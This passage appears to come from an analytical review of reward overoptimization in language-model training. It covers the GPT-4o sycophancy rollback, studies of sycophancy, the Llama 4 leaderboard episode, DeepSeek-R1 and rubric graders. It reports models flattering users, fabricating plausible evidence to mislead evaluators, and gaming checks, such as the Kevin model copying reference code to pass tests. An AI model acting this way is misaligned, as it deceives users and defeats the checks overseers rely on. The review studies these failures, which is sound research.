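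The deletion test gives some reason to suspect that the gold models overvalue formatting. Removing headers and bold text lowered the proxy score by 0.174 standard deviations and the gold score by 0.313, so the gold models rewarded these features more than the proxy did. Removing all formatting, including list markers, lowered the proxy score by 0.485 and the gold score by 0.216. Headers can make an answer easier to read, so some of their effect on the gold score may be deserved, but the experiment cannot determine how much without human readers.

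A gold model trained on human comparisons learns any preference for length in those comparisons. Suppose that padding an answer raises the proxy score by 0.5 points and the gold score by 0.3, because labelers tended to like padding, but that users would see no benefit in it on reflection. A synthetic experiment would count 0.3 points as a real improvement and only the other 0.2 as reward-model error. But all 0.5 points would be worthless to users, and the 0.3 would be label–intent mismatch. The gold score could therefore keep rising while answers became needlessly long.

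Synthetic experiments can detect when only the proxy overvalues length, the error Stiennon and colleagues found when they tested edits that shortened summaries. To measure cases where the standard used to judge the proxy also overvalues length, researchers need judgments from people who use the answers, or at least from people with enough time to notice that much of an answer is unnecessary.

### Style on a public leaderboard

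The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is an example of style influencing human judgments directly. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into Elo-like ratings. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in software developer Simon Willison's *llama 4*, cited a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, and users found that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers.

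According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labeled the model as optimized for "conversationality". Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions. LMArena said the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, announced that it would add the public version and changed its policies for developers. The public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

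LMArena also offers a ranking with style control, which adds length and formatting differences to the Bradley–Terry model as explanatory variables. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons with another has a Bradley–Terry score 0.41 points higher. If style differences account for 0.25 of those points, the adjusted lead is 0.16 points and the adjusted win rate is 54%. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental Llama 4 model dropped from second place to fifth with style control.

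The drop suggests that style won the model some of its votes, but it does not suggest that a reward model overvalued style. People cast the votes, and Meta does not say in its statements how it produced the experimental version. If Meta used a reward model, that model may have predicted the voters' choices accurately. The votes also do not show whether people would want such answers in daily use, and without knowing that, one cannot tell a legitimate preference from label–intent mismatch.

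Statistical controls for style estimate its effect from answers that also differ in other ways, so they may penalize a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information. They also adjust only for measured features, so a model can still win votes with qualities that are harder to measure, such as flattery.

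## Sycophancy: a deployment failure and the studies behind it

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in two posts how the update had passed the company's checks. By then, researchers had been studying sycophancy for about three years, and their experiments help show how much of it comes from training on human preferences.

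### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and the fuller account on May 2.

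OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these rewards shape the resulting model. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

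OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, so the new reward had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In the shorter post, OpenAI explains the problem more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

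Neither post gives the weights of the rewards or reports a test that removes one change at a time. OpenAI's explanation is therefore a diagnosis by people who could see the training run rather than an experimental result.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include an evaluation of sycophancy. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy evaluations to the process, and committed to blocking launches over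 behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Comparison with the synthetic testbed

In a synthetic experiment, the gold reward would reveal such a failure. At OpenAI, user approval was part of both the reward and the evaluation. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both, so the A/B tests could not serve as a gold reward.

This makes the incident a case of label–intent mismatch. Users in the A/B test approved of the update, at least over a short trial. If reward-model error had been the only problem, they should have been disappointed, because the new reward would have overestimated how much users liked flattering answers. The update failed by a different standard, which OpenAI and many users applied after seeing more of its behavior. Gao and colleagues had named this kind of failure and excluded it from their experiment. OpenAI does not report how accurately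 the new reward predicted users' ratings, so reward-model error may also have contributed.

The testbed also has one fixed proxy, whereas OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and the reward based on user ratings scores it 1 point above. With respective weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.1 points higher. If the policy flatters 20% of the time before training, then in the exact solution to the penalized objective with β = 0.05, it would flatter 0.5% of the time under the first mixture and 65% under the second.

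Both rewards in this example are equally accurate before and after the change. A curve of quality against KL distance, fitted under the first mixture, would not predict what happens under the second. This may be why changes that each looked harmless in separate tests could cause problems together, although OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm it.

### How much people prefer agreement

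Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found sycophancy in models trained with RLHF to be helpful. In their multiple-choice questions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks for the model's opinion about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this work among the evidence that sycophancy tends to grow with model size. But few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and the test could not show whether human preferences had caused the behavior.

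Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) for sycophancy in more ordinary requests. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants used that name in their analysis, even though they could identify the real poet if asked.

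To find out whether people's choices reward such behavior, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from these features:

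P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much the feature matters. This model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

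The strongest features changed the probability of winning by only about 6 percentage points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points. Optimization can magnify this small difference. In the exact solution with β = 0.05, a lead of that size multiplies a response's likelihood relative to its rival's by about 124. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on what else the reward favors.

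A weakness of this analysis is that it does not separate agreement with a mistake from agreement with something true. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. In a validation test, the model's judgments matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

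They applied the grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published data, crowdworkers acted as users. LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, collected votes from actual users. Community Alignment gathered choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

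| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly preferred responses that agreed with the user, and the agreement was often deserved. Even this preference could cause sycophancy if a reward model learned to reward agreement with valid claims and then also rewarded agreement with invalid ones. That would be reward-model error, which more comparisons involving mistaken users could correct. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is more worrying because the voters themselves favored the response that validated the user, which is label–intent mismatch.

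Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. This might explain why Chatbot Arena differs so much from Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up. But the comparison fits the conjecture only loosely. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies to their own messages, and their preference for agreement on invalid moral claims was small, perhaps because they were playing a role and did not hold the views they expressed.

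### Preference models and mistaken beliefs

A preference model may favor sycophancy more or less than the people who labeled its data. Sharma and colleagues compared the two on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a plain correction, and a language model wrote two other replies: a longer correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The sycophantic reply was the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 samples, so it was unusually polished.

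The preference model used to train Claude 2 had learned helpfulness from people's judgments and harmlessness from an AI system's. It scored the sycophantic reply above the plain correction 95% of the time, though much of this may reflect the difference in detail and polish. The sycophantic reply usually lost to the longer correction, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

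Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so those who chose agreement did not do so because it pleased them, and some were presumably persuaded. For difficult claims, then, using independent labelers does not remove the mismatch unless they have the knowledge or the time to check.

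Sharma and colleagues also prompted a model to write sycophantic replies to the misconceptions, then used this preference model to choose the best of 4,096. Selection made the replies more truthful on average. But on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always prefers the truth chose them.

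### When optimization increases sycophancy

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n up to 32, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to about 2.5 nats from the starting policy. This made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model increasingly repeated misattributions and tailored its feedback to the user's taste. The same preference model could therefore raise or lower the same kind of sycophancy, depending on the method, the starting policy and the prompts.

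The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of the text shown to the preference model. Best-of-n sampling with this prefix gave less sycophantic answers than best-of-n sampling without it. So even where optimizing against the original preference model reduced sycophancy, a further reduction was possible.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when the behavior should grow. Suppose that a fraction p of the initial policy's responses agree with a user's false belief. In the exact solution to the penalized objective, this fraction changes by

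p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is the average over the others, and Z is the average over all of them. Sycophancy grows when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost always corrects a particular mistake, so a little optimization has hardly any sycophancy to amplify. It is largest when the policy is undecided.

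When optimization is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward. When optimization is strong, rare high scores matter more than averages, so the effect can reverse. As an invented best-of-n example, suppose 70% of responses correct the user and score 1 point, while 30% agree with the user. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5.

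| n | Chosen answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

Agreeing responses score far lower on average, so mild selection nearly eliminates them, but stronger selection almost always picks a charming agreeing response. A developer who tested this reward model with best-of-4 would conclude that it discourages sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' different results for best-of-n and reinforcement learning may have another cause, but the example shows why a fall in sycophancy under light optimization is weak evidence about heavier training.

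Shapira and colleagues found that, if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly, the average reward gap is determined by the labels' average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. This average can be negative even when judges favor agreement in most pairs. In a hypothetical dataset, judges prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair and 1% of the time in a tenth, all equally common. The average log-odds is −0.09, because the preference for correction in the tenth kind is strong enough to outweigh the other nine. A few pairs in which judges strongly prefer the correction might therefore offset a mild general preference for agreement.

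Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicted. A policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

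The theory also fits the synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which sycophancy that the proxy reward did not favor persisted but did not increase. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, user ratings could have given agreement itself an advantage.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing is β · log(m₁/m₀), applied only where m₁ is larger than m₀. In the earlier example with two rewards, this is 0.1 points, exactly the flattering answer's lead under the second mixture. Shapira and colleagues studied the penalty only in theory. Using it in training would require a detector that recognizes both false beliefs and subtle agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

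### Convincing people of wrong answers

A model can win approval for a wrong answer through sycophancy, but also by arguing for it well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to argue well for wrong answers. They used tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's approval with correctness.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, once on a reward model built for this task and once on a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests. These imitated the simple tests that human evaluators had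 written in a pilot study.

The human evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

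| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. After training, the models fabricated more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort.

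If these results hold, they describe the GPT-4o problem in measurable terms, with approval rising while quality stays flat. A developer who relied on approval would see only progress, and a conventional synthetic testbed would not detect the problem.

But the experiment may not represent ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may explain a significant portion of the findings. When they corrected these problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post about the critique, they caution that their evidence is "not comprehensive". They also distinguish feedback from users from the paid annotator feedback that the original paper studied. According to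 a commenter on LessWrong, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded correctness directly. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This result is reassuring about their version of PPO, but the control bypassed the learned reward models, so it cannot rule out faults in them. The programming experiment is also limited because its reward did not come from people's judgments of programs. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will naturally produce programs that pass other easy tests. The study shows how human checks could fail, but after the failed replication it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes them fail.

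### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Tests of finished assistants cannot separate the effects of these stages. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, therefore tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 used DPO for preference training, and SmolLM3 used a related method called APO.

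They used three tests. One of them, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. The user's rebuttals escalate to an appeal to authority or a citation that looks invented.

The second test reuses Perez and colleagues' questions about politics, philosophy and language research. A score of 50% on it would mean that the model agrees with the user as often as it disagrees. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures how often a model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

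| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
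| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. Most of the sycophancy on the opinion and advice tests was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on Perez and colleagues' questions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training. Between pretraining and the final version, every model became less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to share the user's opinions, so combining the three tests into a single sycophancy score would hide these opposite changes.

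Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Preference data did not score consistently higher than supervised fine-tuning data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in the supervised stage as in the preference stage. Within the preference data, however, the chosen responses scored slightly higher on average than the rejected ones for all three models.

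These results are evidence against the idea that preference training is always the main cause of sycophancy, but they do not rule it out as the main cause in GPT-4o. The three models are small, and none of their developers trained them on thumbs-up ratings from hundreds of millions of users. Much of their supervised data also came from larger, preference-trained models, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this data could have introduced sycophancy.

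### Sycophancy from judges and user profiles

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy without any human labels. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that tend to make an automated judge favor agreement. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps, with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing them. Because the researchers chose these values for their likely effect, the result shows that a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy, but not how often they do. Values picked at random raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

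They found a larger effect without any training. Their test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages that invite agreement, each labeled by whether the user's claim deserves it. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy only in some cases. This result suggests that personal context may have a broader effect, although a synthetic profile differs from ChatGPT's memory. A conversation with a different invented person also increased agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it, so added length does not explain the increase. Evaluations that use only isolated questions could therefore underestimate sycophancy toward returning users.

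## What developers' reports disclose and leave out

Developers publish accounts of training to describe a new model or explain a failure, and rarely to test predictions about overoptimization, so they report different measurements. The table compares ten accounts from 2020 to 2026. Three recent ones describe training that relied at least partly on automatic checks instead of learned rewards: *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes code for graphics processors; and the report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 agents. A dash means that the table lists no disclosure, though the developer may have run a test without publishing it.

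| Account | Source of reward | KL | Second reward model | Human judgment | Retraining | Exploits described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human comparisons | Distances | — | Policies at several distances | Comparisons from trained policies added | Stock pleas for help, extra length |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Human comparisons | — | Yes | Finished models | — | One-sided quotations, as a risk |
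| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Human comparisons | Penalty | — | Mostly finished models | — | Needless hedging |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Human comparisons | Distances | Yes | Versions saved during training | About weekly | Evasive replies to sensitive requests |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Human comparisons | Penalty | Yes | Major versions | Five versions | No divergence observed |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Human comparisons | — | — | Annotations every round | Six rounds | Emojis, exclamation points, apologies |
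| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | Rules, plus a model trained on AI judgments | Penalty | — | Finished model | — | Reward rose while coding got worse |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025 | Several rewards, including user ratings | — | — | Testers and A/B tests before launch | — | Flattery and agreement |
| *Kevin*, 2025 | Automatic checks of code | — | — | — | Checks tightened | Copying the reference code |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, 2026 | Task checks and a grader | — | — | — | Environments repaired during the run | Cheating in training environments |

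Only Anthropic's 2022 report and Meta's Llama 2 paper have an entry in every column of the table, and of the two only Anthropic's gives measured KL distances. The later accounts describe exploits but give little of the information needed to place them on a curve of quality against KL distance.

A KL penalty coefficient is a poor substitute for a measurement of how far the policy moved from its starting point. Anthropic and DeepSeek both used a coefficient of 0.001, but their penalties are not comparable. Anthropic subtracted the penalty from a preference model's score. DeepSeek used GRPO, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and put the KL term directly in the training loss. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty limited movement since the last replacement rather than total distance from the start.

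### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without demonstrations. The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran code on test cases. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

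For these tasks DeepSeek did not use neural reward models, because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken substantial computing resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek did not claim that retraining fails, and fresh comparisons from later policies had helped in Anthropic's tests.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave these reasons without showing evidence. DeepSeek later published a longer version in *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer-reviewed. The supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a short section on reward hacking and another on failed attempts.

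DeepSeek tried without success to use process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. DeepSeek writes in the supplement that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues. But that experiment used models that scored whole answers, and the gold reward improved substantially before it fell, so the experiment does not show that hacking is inevitable. Because DeepSeek's view rests partly on the synthetic results, it does not independently confirm them. DeepSeek did find process reward models good at choosing the best of several answers, which fits the pattern that light optimization against an imperfect model still helps.

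### A helpfulness reward that rose while coding got worse

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages. The last stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and learned rewards for general requests.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to reduce any bias toward the first or second position, and DeepSeek averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a score difference above 1 and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user would read. A separate safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe,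 and it also scored the reasoning before the summary.

DeepSeek reports reward hacking with its helpfulness reward model. Its evidence is a plot of one run of about 700 steps, in which the reward rose while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. The reward axis runs from 3 to 5. The axis for the share of problems solved on the first attempt runs from 28% to 36%, so the loss was at most a few percentage points.

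The plotted run is probably not the one that produced the released model. DeepSeek trained that model for 1,700 steps in the final stage and used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The released model's coding benchmark results also improved during this stage.

| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
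|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench, problems solved | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, correct answers | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The first two benchmarks improved most, but they are not independent of the reward. Both use a version of GPT-4 to compare answers, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to have DeepSeek-V3 label the reward model's training pairs. A policy that learned to score well with one language-model judge given these instructions would probably also score well with another. The results therefore can't show how much of the gain people would notice. The supplement does include R1's position on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but that ranking is for the finished model and doesn't isolate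 the effect of the last stage.

The plot may not be an example of overoptimization. It resembles the first synthetic prediction in that one measure rises while another falls, but in the synthetic experiments both measures concern the same quality, whereas DeepSeek compared a reward for helpfulness with a programming test. The policy might have become more helpful on general requests while losing some programming skill, much as InstructGPT lost ground on reading benchmarks. DeepSeek suggests that the reward model may contain biases that lead the policy away from what people prefer, but the plot doesn't measure those preferences.

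To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. When the same paper tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language stayed consistent but the coding score fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted this decline because readers prefer consistent language, but treated the other decline in coding as evidence of hacking. Both judgments may be right, but the coding score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

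DeepSeek could have run a better test by using DeepSeek-V3 to compare responses from different points in the run. V3 had supplied the labels, as the gold model does in a synthetic testbed. If V3 had rated the later responses lower, the reward model would have been at fault, but if V3 had rated them higher while people rated them lower, the fault would have been in V3's judgments. The published plot shows only the reward and the coding score, against training steps instead of KL distance, so it can't be used to test the synthetic formulas either.

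DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps of training with preference rewards. Each step in the first stage used 512 responses. If the last stage used the same number per step, those 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, although some answered reasoning problems and did not get a preference reward. Meta's longest PPO runs for Llama 2 used about the same total. The models and algorithms differ too much to establish a common limit, but companies appear to keep training on learned preferences short. DeepSeek says it limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps for tasks without a reliable reward.

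### Rewards from tests

In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the researcher Emma Jordan explains that reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable answers better than it suits people's reading preferences, which are subjective. But even a test is only a proxy for the intended behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploits by what the policy takes advantage of, and only some of them involve a model of human preferences. The policy may add surface features such as length, find shortcuts that skip the intended reasoning, exploit a grader's biases, or interfere with the tests and tools.

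*Kevin* describes how its developers trained models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to replace operations in the PyTorch library. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the existing PyTorch code or called it indirectly. The output passed the correctness check, so the model received a reward without writing a kernel.

The developers explain that such cheating grows when the task is too hard for the model. GRPO computes the advantage of a response, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, as

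(reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If only one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1, by cheating, and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.9. If seven honest attempts had also earned a reward of 1, the cheating attempt's advantage would be 1. The same exploit is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly when the policy cannot yet do the task.

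A more capable 32-billion-parameter base model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, the larger model combined only the simple ones and used PyTorch for the ones worth optimizing. The developers responded with a stricter check that gave no reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators.

The synthetic curves do not describe this situation well. A pass-or-fail reward gives an honest success and an undetected exploit the same score, so in the exact solution to the penalized objective, training raises the probability of both by the same factor and their ratio never changes. The table applies this to two invented tasks under very strong optimization.

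| Task | Honest successes | Undetected exploits | Honest after training | Exploits after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

On the hard task, nearly every passing answer is a cheat, but true success has still risen from 0.1% to 9%. It rises on both tasks and never falls. The proxy reward has a maximum, which a policy can reach at a KL distance of 1.6 nats on the easy task and 4.5 on the hard one. Moving further does not increase the proxy reward, so it cannot keep growing in proportion to d.

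The exact solution treats every prompt separately, so it does not account for a fall in true success. In a neural network, training on one prompt also changes behavior on others. A policy that learns to cheat on hard problems may therefore start cheating on easy ones that it used to solve. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed for such effects, which tracks a true reward alongside the verifiable reward used in training. Some of the trained models cheated and others did not. The researchers also tested the models on two sets of programming problems outside the testbed. Among answers that passed the visible tests, cheating was less common on the harder set than on the easier one for every model, but it did not disappear.

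### Rewards from rubrics and graders

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes cited answers. Its developers use a separate rubric for each question and give each criterion a weight. They argue that concrete criteria leave less room for the grader's biases and make scores more consistent.

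A hypothetical rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 3 points for stating a maximum dose, 2 for listing side effects and 1 for mentioning interactions with other drugs. A long answer that covers all three earns 6 points even if it also contains two false claims, unless a criterion forbids them. If the stated dose is wrong, awarding the 3 points is a grader error when the rubric requires the correct dose, but even a perfect grader would award them when the rubric only requires that a dose be stated.

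*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two sources of failure on medical and scientific tasks. When a weak grader supplied the reward, some of the policy's gains did not carry over when a panel of stronger models from other families graded the answers. Stronger graders substantially reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. Even with stronger graders, training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and judges who did not use the rubric rated them lower overall.

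The distinction resembles the one between reward-model error and label–intent mismatch. A better grader fixes the first kind of failure, but following a flawed rubric more faithfully can make the second worse. The study is also closer to a full test than most because it measures quality by a standard outside the reward, although that standard came from a panel of language models. The researchers checked the panel against experts' judgments of individual criteria and acknowledge that the panel and the graders might share errors.

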